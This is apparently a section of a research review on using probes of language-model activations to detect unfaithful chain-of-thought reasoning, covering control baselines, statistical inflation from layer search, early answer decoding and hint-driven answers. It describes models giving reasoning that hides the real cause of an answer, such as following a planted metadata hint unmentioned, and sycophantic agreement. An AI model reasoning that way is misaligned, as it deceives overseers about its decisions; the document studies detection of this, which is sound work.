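Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score comes from its own capacity to learn. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. A probe might learn that "walk" is usually a verb without finding anything grammatical in the activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a control task that assigns a random label to each word in the vocabulary and uses that label for every occurrence of the word.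 A probe can memorize these labels and apply them when the same words recur in the test set. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on part-of-speech tagging than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

Unlike a control task, shuffling the labels of individual examples leaves no rule to memorize, so the score on new examples should be close to chance, and the baseline mainly measures how much scores vary by luck. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes models for geographical knowledge, shuffles the labels ten times and takes the average. For numerical labels, its measure is 1 − (probe error ÷ control error), which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than the control.

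Low selectivity does not show that the activations lack the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. If an activation identifies the word, it also contains what is needed to look up the word's random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

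In a chain of thought, a token's position can be as useful a shortcut for a probe as the identity of a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from the chain will succeed, and patches from earlier positions succeed more often. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do by recognizing the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at that position but breaks the link between each state and its label. Probes with the real labels beat those with shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they capture something beyond position.

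Another comparison is with a probe trained on an untrained network. The network's weights are random, but its activations still depend on the words in the prompt, and the probe can use that. If a probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its score is no evidence that the model learned to represent the property. *Probing via Prompting* describes control tasks as a complement to this baseline, because they test how much the probe itself contributes to the score, while the baseline tests the effect of training.

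For rationalization, the most important baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text. Before the model generates any text, its activations are a function of the prompt, so they add no information beyond the prompt and the model's weights. A probe may still make that information much easier to extract. But if word counts predict the label equally well, the probe may be using the same words.

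In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared several kinds of probe with a text classifier that weights words by how distinctive they are (TF-IDF), using nine tasks that involve analysing chains of thought. On their seven main tasks, with test data that differed from the training data, the text classifier and the attention probes both scored well above chance on average. The trained methods also outperformed GPT-5.2, which read the chain of thought, on six of the nine tasks. A trained probe may therefore beat an untrained text monitor because of its training labels rather than the activations, and only a comparison with a trained text classifier can separate the two effects.

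They also tried to remove shortcuts. Longer chains of reasoning were more likely to be near their end, so when the task was to predict whether a model would soon stop reasoning, they balanced the two labels within each 500-token range of lengths and for each prompt.

A text baseline would also help interpret a result from Ye and colleagues, who probed Gemma 2 9B for stack depth (the number of brackets still open) on a bracket-matching task. The probes recovered the depth with 82% accuracy, although the model got none of the final answers right. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents the structure but fails to use it. However, they take the depth labels from the written reasoning steps, so the probes may partly reflect what the model had just written, and a text classifier could probably recover many of the labels too.

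### What a search does to the best score

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 50 positive and 50 negative examples, and the activations contain no information about the label. The AUC will average 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√((50 + 50 + 1) / (12 × 50 × 50)) ≈ 0.058.

A single probe with no signal has about a 4% chance of reaching an AUC of 0.6. If the researcher tests 40 layers and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.6 is 82%. The next table shows the average AUC of the best probe when none has any signal, again assuming independence.

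| Probes searched | 100 test examples | 1,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 671 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In practice the inflation is smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and so their scores are correlated. It also matters less when the signal is strong. Cox and colleagues calculate each layer's AUC on their 500 test questions and report the best layer, so their scores are slightly too high. But with 500 questions and no signal, the best of 40 independent layers would have an average AUC of about 0.56, far below most of their results.

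Choosing the layer on validation data avoids inflating test accuracy, since luck on the validation set does not carry over to the test set. Choosing one layer for many conditions also limits the inflation. To recover the hinted option, Mirtaheri and Belkin use a single layer for each model, the one with the best average accuracy across all datasets and hint types.

When there is too little data for a separate validation set, a permutation test can correct for the search. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats everything that influenced the reported score, including the fits at every layer and position and the choice of the best, and records the winning score. Repeating this many times shows how good the best score tends to be when there is no signal. If *B* is the number of shuffles and *k* is the number whose best score equals or beats the real one, then

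*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*B* + 1).

In an invented example, the best of 40 layers has an AUC of 0.66 on 100 test examples. For a layer chosen in advance, the probability of scoring that high by chance is about 0.003. But if the researcher shuffles the labels 999 times, refits the probes at all 40 layers each time, and finds that the best layer reaches 0.66 in 79 of the shuffles, then *p* = 80/1,000 = 0.08. Refitting only the selected layer after each shuffle would make the *p*-value too small, because the test would not account for choosing the best of 40 layers.

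The shuffle must also preserve the structure of the data. If 200 questions share a template and a label, they must still share a label after shuffling. Otherwise the test would count one template as 200 independent pieces of evidence and make the result look far more certain than it is. The number of shuffles also limits how small *p* can be. With ten shuffles, the minimum is 1/11, or about 0.09.

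### The template probe in Llama 3.3 70B

Arcuschin and colleagues used probes to test whether a model's lean towards Yes or No is present before it starts reasoning. They used two question templates for each of 29 properties. Yes is the correct answer to half the questions in each template, so a model without a lean would answer Yes about half the time. For every question, they recorded activations of Llama 3.3 70B at various positions in the prompt and trained linear probes to predict how often the model answered Yes across the question's whole template.

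They held out one property at a time. Each probe was trained on the other 28 and then predicted the Yes frequency for both templates of the missing one. This is a demanding split in one respect, since the probe cannot succeed by memorizing a template. They measured error by the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ(*f* − *f̂*)² / Σ(*f* − *f̄*)².

Here *f* is the true Yes frequency, *f̂* is the predicted one, and *f̄* is the average. A perfect probe has an FVU of 0, and one that always predicts *f̄* has an FVU of 1. A probe without signal can have an FVU above 1, because it has to estimate *f̄* from the other properties and may also fit noise.

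The search covered layers 20 to 80 and 11 token positions, or 671 combinations if it included every layer. The best probe, at layer 44 on a colon, had an FVU of 32.99%, so it explained about 67% of the variance between templates. The next best were at layers 35 and 54, also on the colon.

There are thousands of questions but only 58 distinct labels, which come in 29 related pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests. More questions make each Yes frequency more precise without adding new frequencies to predict.

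The probability of getting this result by chance depends heavily on how many of the labels are independent. To explain 67% of the variance, a probe's predictions must have a correlation of at least 0.82 with the true frequencies. With 29 independent properties, an uninformative probe would reach that correlation with a probability of roughly 1 in 35 million, and the probability that at least one of 671 such probes would reach it is at most about 1 in 50,000. But the properties are not independent. At least ten of the 29 concern the latitude or longitude of places such as American cities, colleges and postal areas, and the model's answers may lean the same way on many of them. If the 29 properties were equivalent to only 12 independent ones, the probability would rise to about 1 in 1,800 for a single probe and at most 37% across all 671. The true figure for all 671 should be lower because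 the probes' scores are correlated, but chance would be harder to rule out.

A permutation test of the whole search would give a better answer. Each run would shuffle the Yes frequencies among properties, ideally only those of a similar kind, while keeping each pair of templates together. It would then refit all 671 probes on all 29 splits, for a total of 19,459 fits, and record the lowest FVU. With a ridge regression on the average activation of each template, each fit would take little time because it would involve only 56 training points.

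Arcuschin and colleagues ran a permutation test in an earlier version of the paper, which had 37 properties, but the test involved no probes, so it cannot correct for the search. They shuffled Yes frequencies across questions 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced differences between templates as large as the real ones. This is good evidence that the models' leans differ from template to template. The leans were modest, with the variance between templates 1% to 7.5% of the variance within them, depending on the model. Even at 7.5%, a probe that explained two thirds of the differences between templates would account for less than 5% of the variation between individual questions.

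The probe results come from a single random seed, which set the probes' starting weights and the split used to decide when to stop training. Running other seeds would show how stable the results are. The three best layers are nine or ten apart, which is a reason to check. Each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so a signal at layer 44 should be nearly as strong at layers 43 and 45.

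Another problem is that Arcuschin and colleagues do not say which colon they used. The only colon in the standard prompt's fixed wording comes after "a question with a clear YES or NO answer about" some topic and before the question itself. If they used that one, the activation could reflect the topic but nothing in the question, because information in the model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If both templates for a property share the same topic, the activation would not show whether the question asked about "longer" or "shorter", and the probe would have to make the same prediction for both. It could still do well if the two templates usually lean the same way, which the earlier version reports for some properties.

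In that case, the probe might work by recognizing topics. If it learned from other datasets that the model tends to answer No about latitude, it could make the same prediction for a new latitude dataset using only information about the words in the prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues report no text baseline. A simple one would be a regression on the words in the topic, fitted with the same 29 splits. If this baseline matched the probe, the probe's result would show that the lean depends on the topic, but not that the model represents the lean itself.

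In this one model, activations that precede the reasoning predict much of the variation in Yes frequency across properties left out of training. This result cannot identify which individual answers the model rationalized, because the label is an average over correct and incorrect answers. There is also no steering test to show whether the direction affects any of those answers.

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest using such probes to flag templates with a strong lean, so that a system could reword the prompt. A probe that predicts accurately on new templates would be enough for that purpose, even if it only recognized topics.

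## Reading the final answer before the reasoning is written

Knowing a model's overall tendency on a question template helps little in predicting any single answer. The probes that Cox and colleagues trained on activations from the end of the prompt predict individual answers, usually very well. Their accuracy could mean that the answer is fixed before the reasoning begins. Studies that follow the answer through the reasoning support this explanation for some kinds of question and contradict it for others.

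### Probes at the last token of the prompt

Cox and colleagues tested Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. A typical anachronism question describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. In a typical logic question, the model must use two clues about the order of three books on a shelf to decide whether the black one is leftmost. Each prompt contains four worked examples with reasoning, then the question, with Yes and No randomly assigned to options A and B. The probes predict Yes or No rather than the letter, so they cannot benefit from a model's preference for the first option.

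For each model and task, they fitted a probe at every layer. The table shows the best layer's AUC on the 500 test questions and the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned before answering.

| Task | AUC, lowest to highest | Average AUC | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 0.996 | +1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0.996 | −0.2 |
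| Judging sentences about sport | 0.808–0.961 | 0.910 | +9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0.748 | +9.7 |

Picking the best layer on the test questions biases these scores upwards, though this has little effect on scores close to 1.0. It matters more for logical deduction, where an AUC of 0.69 on 500 questions has a standard error of about 0.024. If 40 layers were equally good and their scores independent, picking the best would add about 0.05, so the true value would be about 0.64. The real bias is probably smaller because scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, and even 0.64 is better than chance, which is 0.5.

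Cox and colleagues observe that AUC tends to be lower on the tasks where reasoning helps more. They infer that models work out their answers to logical deduction questions during the reasoning. However, the pattern is based on only four tasks and is fairly weak. Reasoning helped about as much with sport as with logic, yet the AUCs for sport were much higher.

Within logical deduction, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, with accuracy rising from 65.4% to 89.6%, and had the highest AUC. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC. A likely reason is that the smaller model, which was right only 62% of the time, was often close to guessing. If a guess depends on which words the model happens to sample, no probe on the prompt can predict it. A low AUC can therefore mean that the model is either working out its answer or guessing as it writes.

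None of the five is a reasoning model, meaning one trained with reinforcement learning to deliberate at length before answering. Probes on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms. Other reasoning models do show early signals, at least for choices of action. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a linear probe to predict with very high confidence whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. The probe used activations from before the decision, in some cases from before the first token of reasoning.

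### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, throughout their reasoning instead of only once at the end of the prompt. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

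The study compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. An attention probe used the model's activations up to that point. Forced answering cut off the reasoning and made the model choose an answer letter immediately. A monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the text so far and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or named none if the text didn't indicate one.

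On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy much later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Averaged over all positions, R1's best probe, trained only on MMLU questions, was right 88% of the time on MMLU and 68% on GPQA. Answers were also harder to read in smaller models. In versions of R1 distilled into Qwen models, average probe accuracy on MMLU fell from 73% at 32 billion parameters to 55% at 1.5 billion, which suggests that small models need more reasoning for questions a large model can answer from memory.

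Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without disclosing it. They measure this as the slope of the monitor's accuracy over the course of the reasoning minus the slope of the probe's. If the monitor goes from 0% to 100% while the probe goes from 80% to 100%, the slopes are 1.0 and 0.2, and the rate of performativity is 0.8. For R1, the rate was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so the harder GPQA questions reduced the rate without eliminating it. A rate of zero would show only that the two accuracies rise equally fast. The probe could still be more accurate than the monitor throughout.

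In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. In one published example, the question was what "New World Order" meant. The probe put more than 90% on option B as soon as the prompt ended, but R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the probe's top prediction was the answer that would be right in Python 2 until R1 noted the difference between the versions at step 38. The written reasoning and the probe's prediction then changed together.

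If a probe can already predict the model's answer, the model could stop reasoning early. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending the reasoning once the probe's confidence passed a threshold and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire, the AI company where most of them work, gives the results for a 95% threshold in its summary of the study, *Reasoning Theater*.

| Model | Questions | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
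|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |

Most of the text R1 writes on MMLU is therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right. But the accuracy figures compare the probe's prediction with the correct answer, not with the answer R1 would have given in the end. Further reasoning might have corrected some answers and spoiled others, leaving accuracy about the same.

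The monitor is bound to score badly at the start because it is instructed not to solve the question and to decline when the text shows no leaning. Another capable model that answered the MMLU questions itself would often match R1's final answer from the prompt alone, because both would usually be right. The gap between probe and monitor shows that R1 has not yet disclosed an answer, but it does not show that R1 can no longer change that answer or that the text misreports why R1 chose it. Boppana and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that their account of performative reasoning explains less about post-hoc rationalization.

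These were attention probes. On MMLU, a linear probe on single tokens was right only 31.9% of the time, 56 percentage points below the attention probe and hardly better than the 28.2% of an attention probe trained on random labels. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the answer is readable at certain tokens but not all. They also report results from the layer that did best on the test questions, but that choice could not account for a 56-point gap.

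### Arithmetic with known steps

With exam questions, it is hard to know how many steps an answer requires. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, avoided this problem by writing arithmetic puzzles such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

The models wrote out the steps and were right nearly every time. For each variable, Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe at every token and layer on 10,000 puzzles and tested it on 2,000 more. They counted a value as available from the first token at which some layer's probe was more than 90% accurate.

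In the puzzle above, B takes one addition and A takes two. Before Qwen 2.5 7B began its reasoning, the best probe recovered B with 99.7% accuracy but A with only 54.7%. During the reasoning, probes recovered both perfectly. In puzzles with a third step, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, accuracy before the reasoning was 99.8% for C, 49.0% for B and 25.1% for A. The order of the equations did not change the pattern. Across nine models tested on two-step puzzles, the final answer never passed the threshold before the reasoning, while the one-step value passed it in all but the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B.

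So the models did some of the work in advance but did not have the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar result for grade-school word problems, without using probes. It describes stopping Qwen 2.5 models after each step of their reasoning and asking for the answer. After one step, these models got fewer than 5% as many problems right as they did after reasoning in full.

Kudo and colleagues also tested puzzles containing an equation that had no bearing on the answer. The worked examples in the prompt showed that it could be ignored, but probes still recovered its value with 99.1% accuracy before Qwen wrote its reasoning. Qwen had apparently computed every value it could in one step, whether or not the answer depended on it.

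To test whether the early value of B influenced the final answer, they replaced the activations from which probes could read B with activations from a puzzle where B had a different value. When Qwen then wrote its own reasoning, its answer matched the new value in every case. But when they made it keep the reasoning it had written for the original puzzle, its answer never changed. The early value therefore affected the answer by changing what the model wrote. This is almost the reverse of rationalization, because the written steps determined the answer even though the model had computed one of them in advance.

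### First guesses that reasoning overturns

The model in the puzzles had part of the answer early, but a model can also have a complete answer early and then abandon it. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, studied these first guesses in DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller reasoning models. They asked each question 64 times with prompts that made the model answer without reasoning, then compared these direct answers with the answer it gave after reasoning normally.

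When asked how many Rs there are in "strawberry", R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted three. It then wrote "But I thought strawberry has two Rs" and recounted several times before answering three. Across letter-counting questions, R1 likewise wrote 32% more when its direct answers were far from its final answer than when they were close.

The table compares the accuracy of the most common direct answer with the accuracy of the final one.

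| Model | Letter counting: direct | Letter counting: final | AIME 2024 mathematics: direct | AIME 2024 mathematics: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% | 3.3% | 76.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 92.6% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 63.3% |

R1's final answer must have differed from its usual first guess on at least 43% of the letter-counting questions, because the first guess was wrong and the final answer was right. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figure is at least 56%.

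These first guesses can be read from the activations. Dang and colleagues averaged the 14-billion-parameter model's activations over the tokens of the question, at the middle layer, and trained a small neural network as a probe to predict the most common direct answer. It predicted that answer correctly for up to 85% of 200 test questions. This figure may be slightly inflated, since they seem to have picked the best of 15 rounds of training by its test score. But the test set was well designed, because the first guess was correct for exactly half the questions. A probe that predicted the correct count would have scored 50%, so this one must have been reading the guess.

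A second probe could still recover the guess 72% of the time from points in the middle of the reasoning, just before words such as "wait". By then the guess often had little influence on the answer. In one test, Dang and colleagues took 100 questions where the usual guess was 2 but the model ended with the correct answer, 3. They interrupted the reasoning after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. On average, the bias towards 2 disappeared after one step, when the model spelled out the word. It faded gradually in the cases where it was strongest.

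In this case, a probe can read an answer before the reasoning begins, but that answer is wrong and the model later discards it. A researcher who looked only at the probe's accuracy might have reported that the model had committed to its answer before reasoning.

The forum post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports the opposite pattern, in which the answer becomes readable only at the end of the reasoning. The post used 500 questions with two options each from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and trained linear probes on single tokens from the last 100 tokens of Gemma 3 27B's reasoning. Probe accuracy was near chance until the last 40 tokens and reached the model's own accuracy, about 86%, only in the last ten.

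The post's author suggests that the model computes its answer very late. This can't be established for the whole chain, because the reasoning averaged 260 tokens and the probes covered only the end of it. The labels were also the correct answers rather than the model's own, so a probe that perfectly predicted the model's answers would have scored only 86%. In *Reasoning Theater*, single-token linear probes failed on questions where attention probes succeeded, so the late rise in the probes' scores may be partly due to the type of probe.

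However, late decisions also appear when the layer is selected more carefully. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose between acting and abstaining, and probed the choice at four points in the reasoning. It selected the layer on data separate from the data used for the final score, over ten splits, and found that the choice became readable late and fairly suddenly.

### From decodable to committed

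Dang and colleagues could separate the first guess from the final answer because the two often differed. A high AUC is harder to interpret when the guess and the answer usually agree.

Suppose a model answers questions such as "Is 57 × 93 greater than 2,000?" by multiplying the numbers in its chain of thought and comparing the result. It cannot do the multiplication any other way, so its reasoning is faithful and it has no answer until that reasoning is finished. A probe that picked up the rough size of the two numbers could still predict almost every answer from the prompt, with an AUC close to 1.0, even though the model had not yet settled on an answer.

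If a model always picks its most probable next token, the prompt fully determines the reasoning and the answer. A powerful enough probe could then predict every answer by reproducing the model's reasoning. A linear probe cannot do that, so its success shows that something closely related to the answer is easy to extract. But that could be the model's answer, the correct answer, or some feature of the question that is correlated with both.

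The published figures are enough to test one of these possibilities. Imagine a probe that reads the correct answer perfectly and nothing else. Its AUC for predicting the *model's* answer would be

AUC = ½ (share of the model's Yes answers that are right + share of its No answers that are right).

If a share *e* of the model's answers is wrong, a probe that tracks only the correct answer can predict the model's answers with an AUC of at most 1 − *e*/2. The AUC is 1 − *e* when Yes and No answers are wrong at the same rate. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 67.2% of the anachronism questions correctly after reasoning, so *e* is 0.328 and the limit is 0.84. Cox and colleagues report an AUC of 0.988, which is above this limit.

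Their probes exceed the limit in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and task, including all ten for anachronisms and social behaviour. Unless the accuracy figures count many unreadable responses as errors, those probes must detect something that predicts the model's mistakes, in addition to the correct answer. For logical deduction, no probe exceeds the limit, so all five results could come from probes that detect only the correct answer, and do so imperfectly.

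A probe can predict a model's mistakes without detecting a commitment to an answer, because mistakes can follow from the wording of a question. A model might wrongly call a sentence anachronistic whenever it mentions a telephone, and argue each time that telephones came later. A probe that detected mentions of telephones would predict those errors, even if the model reached them through its written argument. Cox and colleagues report no text baseline to check for this.

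A more direct test would hold the correct answer fixed. Among questions whose correct answer is Yes, it would measure how well the probe separates those the model answered Yes from those it answered No, and likewise for questions whose correct answer is No. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have an AUC of 0.5 in both groups. The existing data should be enough, since a model that is right on 67.2% of 500 questions gets 164 wrong, and even Gemma 2 9B, the most accurate model on anachronisms, got about 61 wrong. Running a text classifier on the same groups would show whether the activations contain information about the errors that the words do not.

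Repeated sampling provides another test. Cox and colleagues sampled responses with some randomness, so a model could give different answers to the same question. If 12 out of 20 responses end in Yes and 8 in No, the model had not committed to an answer by the end of the prompt, and something after that point determined which answer it gave.

A high AUC limits how often this can happen, but by less than one might expect. Suppose that a share *u* of the questions are coin flips, that the model is certain of the rest, and that its answers are evenly divided between Yes and No. The best possible probe ranks the coin flips between the certain answers, which gives

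AUC = 1 − *u*²/2.

An AUC of 0.996, the average for anachronisms, is therefore possible even if the model is completely undecided on 9% of the questions. The reasoning has the most influence on those questions, so a study of commitment should examine them separately. A researcher could follow the responses to one such question token by token and see when a probe begins to score those that will end in Yes differently from those that will end in No. If the scores separate before the text favours either answer, the model is probably settling on an answer it has not yet written. If they separate only afterwards, the probe may only be detecting what the model has already written.

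Complete agreement between samples would not prove commitment either, because the multiplying model gives the same answer every time. Testing for commitment requires interfering with the reasoning. On anachronisms, removing the reasoning changed few answers, as expected if the models had an answer beforehand, but misleading reasoning changed more than half. Cox and colleagues interpret this as an answer that the model forms early but holds "defeasibly", so that contrary reasoning can overturn it. Such an answer is more a default than a commitment. The finding also applies only to reasoning supplied by someone else, and a model that writes its own may seldom produce reasoning against its default. Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probes' directions, which often changed the answers, but that is a separate kind of evidence.

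A probe can also do poorly at predicting answers that the model reaches without its written reasoning. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B kept all its tested answers when its reasoning was removed, yet the probe's AUC was only 0.690. The tested answers were all correct, so the questions may have been easier than average. The model also processed several more tokens before it had to answer (the ellipsis and the words introducing the answer), and it may have worked out the answer there. If so, it needed only those few tokens and no written reasoning, but it had not finished by the token where the probe was applied.

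## Detecting that a hint drove the answer

A probe that predicts the final answer does not show whether a hint produced that answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore train probes on labels from hint pairs. These labels divide answers into hint-driven (which they call "motivated"), aligned and resistant. Their probes separate these cases better than chance, even before the model starts to reason. Hint-driven answers differ from the others in several ways, however, so it is less clear what the probes detect.

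### Probes before and after the reasoning

The experiments used Qwen 3 8B with its thinking mode on, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The questions came from MMLU, AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. There were three types of hint, and each of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and hint type had its own probes. An early probe uses the residual stream just before the first token of the chain of thought, and a late probe uses it after the last token. The main results come from the nonlinear RFM probe at the last layer. Detection improved in deeper layers for all three models, averaged over datasets and hint types.

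Mirtaheri and Belkin first tested whether the early probe could separate hint-driven answers from all others. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. These figures are averages over datasets or hint types, so the AUC for a single dataset and hint type may fall outside this range.

They then dropped the resistant cases, since the final answer is enough to tell that the model ignored the hint. The remaining answers all match the hint, and the task is to tell whether the model would have given them anyway. On these cases, they compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that served as a text monitor. The monitor received a description of the hint, the full prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, and scored from 0 to 1 how likely it was that the hint had driven the answer. The early probe, which had no access to the reasoning, did about as well as the monitor. The late probe did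 better than the monitor, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

In one case, Qwen answered A to a science question and switched to B when a metadata tag marked B as correct. Its reasoning supported B without mentioning the tag. The monitor classified the answer as not driven by the hint, while the probe flagged the response with a score of 0.954.

### Linear against nonlinear probes

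Mirtaheri and Belkin also fitted linear probes to the same last-layer activations to separate hint-driven from aligned answers. The RFM usually had the higher AUC, and its advantage was clearest before the reasoning. After the reasoning, the RFM was still better for Qwen and Gemma, but linear probes were better for Llama.

The early advantage may arise because the activations encode the hinted option and the model's own leaning separately, so no single direction captures a mismatch between them. The gap could narrow by the end of the reasoning if the model compares the two along the way. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test this explanation.

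Their comparison leaves open whether rationalization has a linear direction. A linear probe that beats chance has found a direction that carries some of the signal, but if an RFM does better, that direction misses some of it. The Llama result doesn't prove that the signal is linear, since a simpler probe can do better by overfitting less. Separate probes for each combination also can't show whether the combinations share a direction, which a general claim about rationalization would require.

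*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* makes a cautious general claim that linear directions in middle-to-late layers encode faithfulness "to some extent". In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) looked for a shared direction but found none. They used FaithCoT-Bench, a set of model responses that human annotators had labeled faithful or unfaithful. Among wrong answers, a linear probe separated the two groups in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.67 on held-out responses, and a small neural network did no better. Among correct answers, a linear probe separated them in Qwen 2.5 7B with an AUC of 0.70.

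But probes trained on wrong answers did not work on correct ones, or vice versa. Their AUC on the other kind of answer, averaged over layers, was between 0.52 and 0.57, which is compatible with chance. The samples were small (Llama had only 26 unfaithful correct answers), so the test could have missed a shared direction.

### Conflict, uncertainty and wrong answers

The hint matches the model's own answer in every aligned case and conflicts with it in every hint-driven case. A probe that detected only this conflict would therefore separate the two groups perfectly, even if it carried no information about whether the model would follow the hint.

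A probe might also detect the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model follows every hint on half of its four-option questions and ignores every hint on the other half. One question of each kind gives eight hinted prompts, of which three are hint-driven, two are aligned and three are resistant. The table shows the AUC of two imaginary probes, each of which detects one thing perfectly and nothing else.

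| What the probe detects | Hint-driven vs aligned | Hint-driven vs resistant | Hint-driven vs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hint conflicts with the model's own answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The model is easily swayed on this question | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The second probe scores 0.75 in the first column because easily swayed questions produce all the hint-driven answers, but also one of the two aligned answers. It can get this score without information about which option the prompt hinted at.

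The last column shows the task on which the early probes scored between 0.65 and 0.82. An imperfect version of either imaginary probe could score in that range. In this example, a probe that detected both conflict and susceptibility would predict perfectly whether the hint changes the answer, but it would still give no information about what the explanation will leave out.

The late probe could also rely on whether the answer is correct, because hint-driven answers are more often wrong. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right without a hint and follows all conflicting hints equally often. Its aligned answers will be right 70% of the time. A conflicting hint can be right only when the model's own answer is wrong, and then only one of the three conflicting options is correct, so hint-driven answers will be right 10% of the time. A probe that detected only whether the answer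 was correct would have an AUC of 0.80.

Text monitors can use the same shortcut. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues) describes an early version of a task in which a "Stanford professor" endorses an answer. The professor could be wrong in that version, and monitors reached an AUC above 0.96, often just by checking the answer. In the final version, the professor is always right.

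Ivanova and colleagues also measured how well uncertainty alone performed. In a separate task, Qwen3-32B judged whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong, sometimes after the user had given an opinion. The researchers sampled 50 responses with the opinion and 50 without it. They counted a response as sycophantic if it agreed with the user on a post where agreement was below 15% without the opinion and rose by more than 30 percentage points with it. On average, the opinion must then account for at least two thirds of the agreeing responses to each such post (30 ÷ 45).

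To measure uncertainty, they interrupted the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer, and calculated the entropy of its answer probabilities, which is high when the model is undecided. Entropy alone gave an AUC of 0.83 on a new set of questions about sarcasm, competitive with their best methods. They warn that some of the "sycophancy" may occur because the model is unsure and the user's opinion tips its answer one way.

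An opinion that tips an unsure model does drive its answer, so the label is still right, but the model may not have settled on the answer before reasoning. The post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that unfaithful chains of thought are often not purely post-hoc. On this view, the hint may influence many small choices during the reasoning, and the reasoning may then help determine the answer. A late probe could succeed in such cases even though the model had no answer to rationalize at the start.

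### Controls that could separate the explanations

Resistant answers provide a simple test of whether a probe detects only conflict, because they involve the same conflict between hint and belief as hint-driven answers. An early probe that separates resistant from hint-driven answers must be detecting something else. Mirtaheri and Belkin have the data for this comparison but report the resistant cases only in combination with the aligned ones. After the reasoning, the comparison is too easy because the final answer reveals which group a response belongs to. A researcher could instead take the late probe trained on hint-driven and aligned answers and apply it to resistant ones. High scores would suggest that the probe responds to conflict.

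Comparing answers to the same question under different hints controls for uncertainty. A question may produce an aligned answer with one hint and a hint-driven answer with another, while the topic, the difficulty and the model's confidence without a hint stay the same. In the imaginary example, the score of the probe for easily swayed questions would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Existing hint-pair data would be enough for this too, since each question appears with every option hinted. A probe could still score well by detecting conflict, so the comparison with resistant answers would still be necessary.

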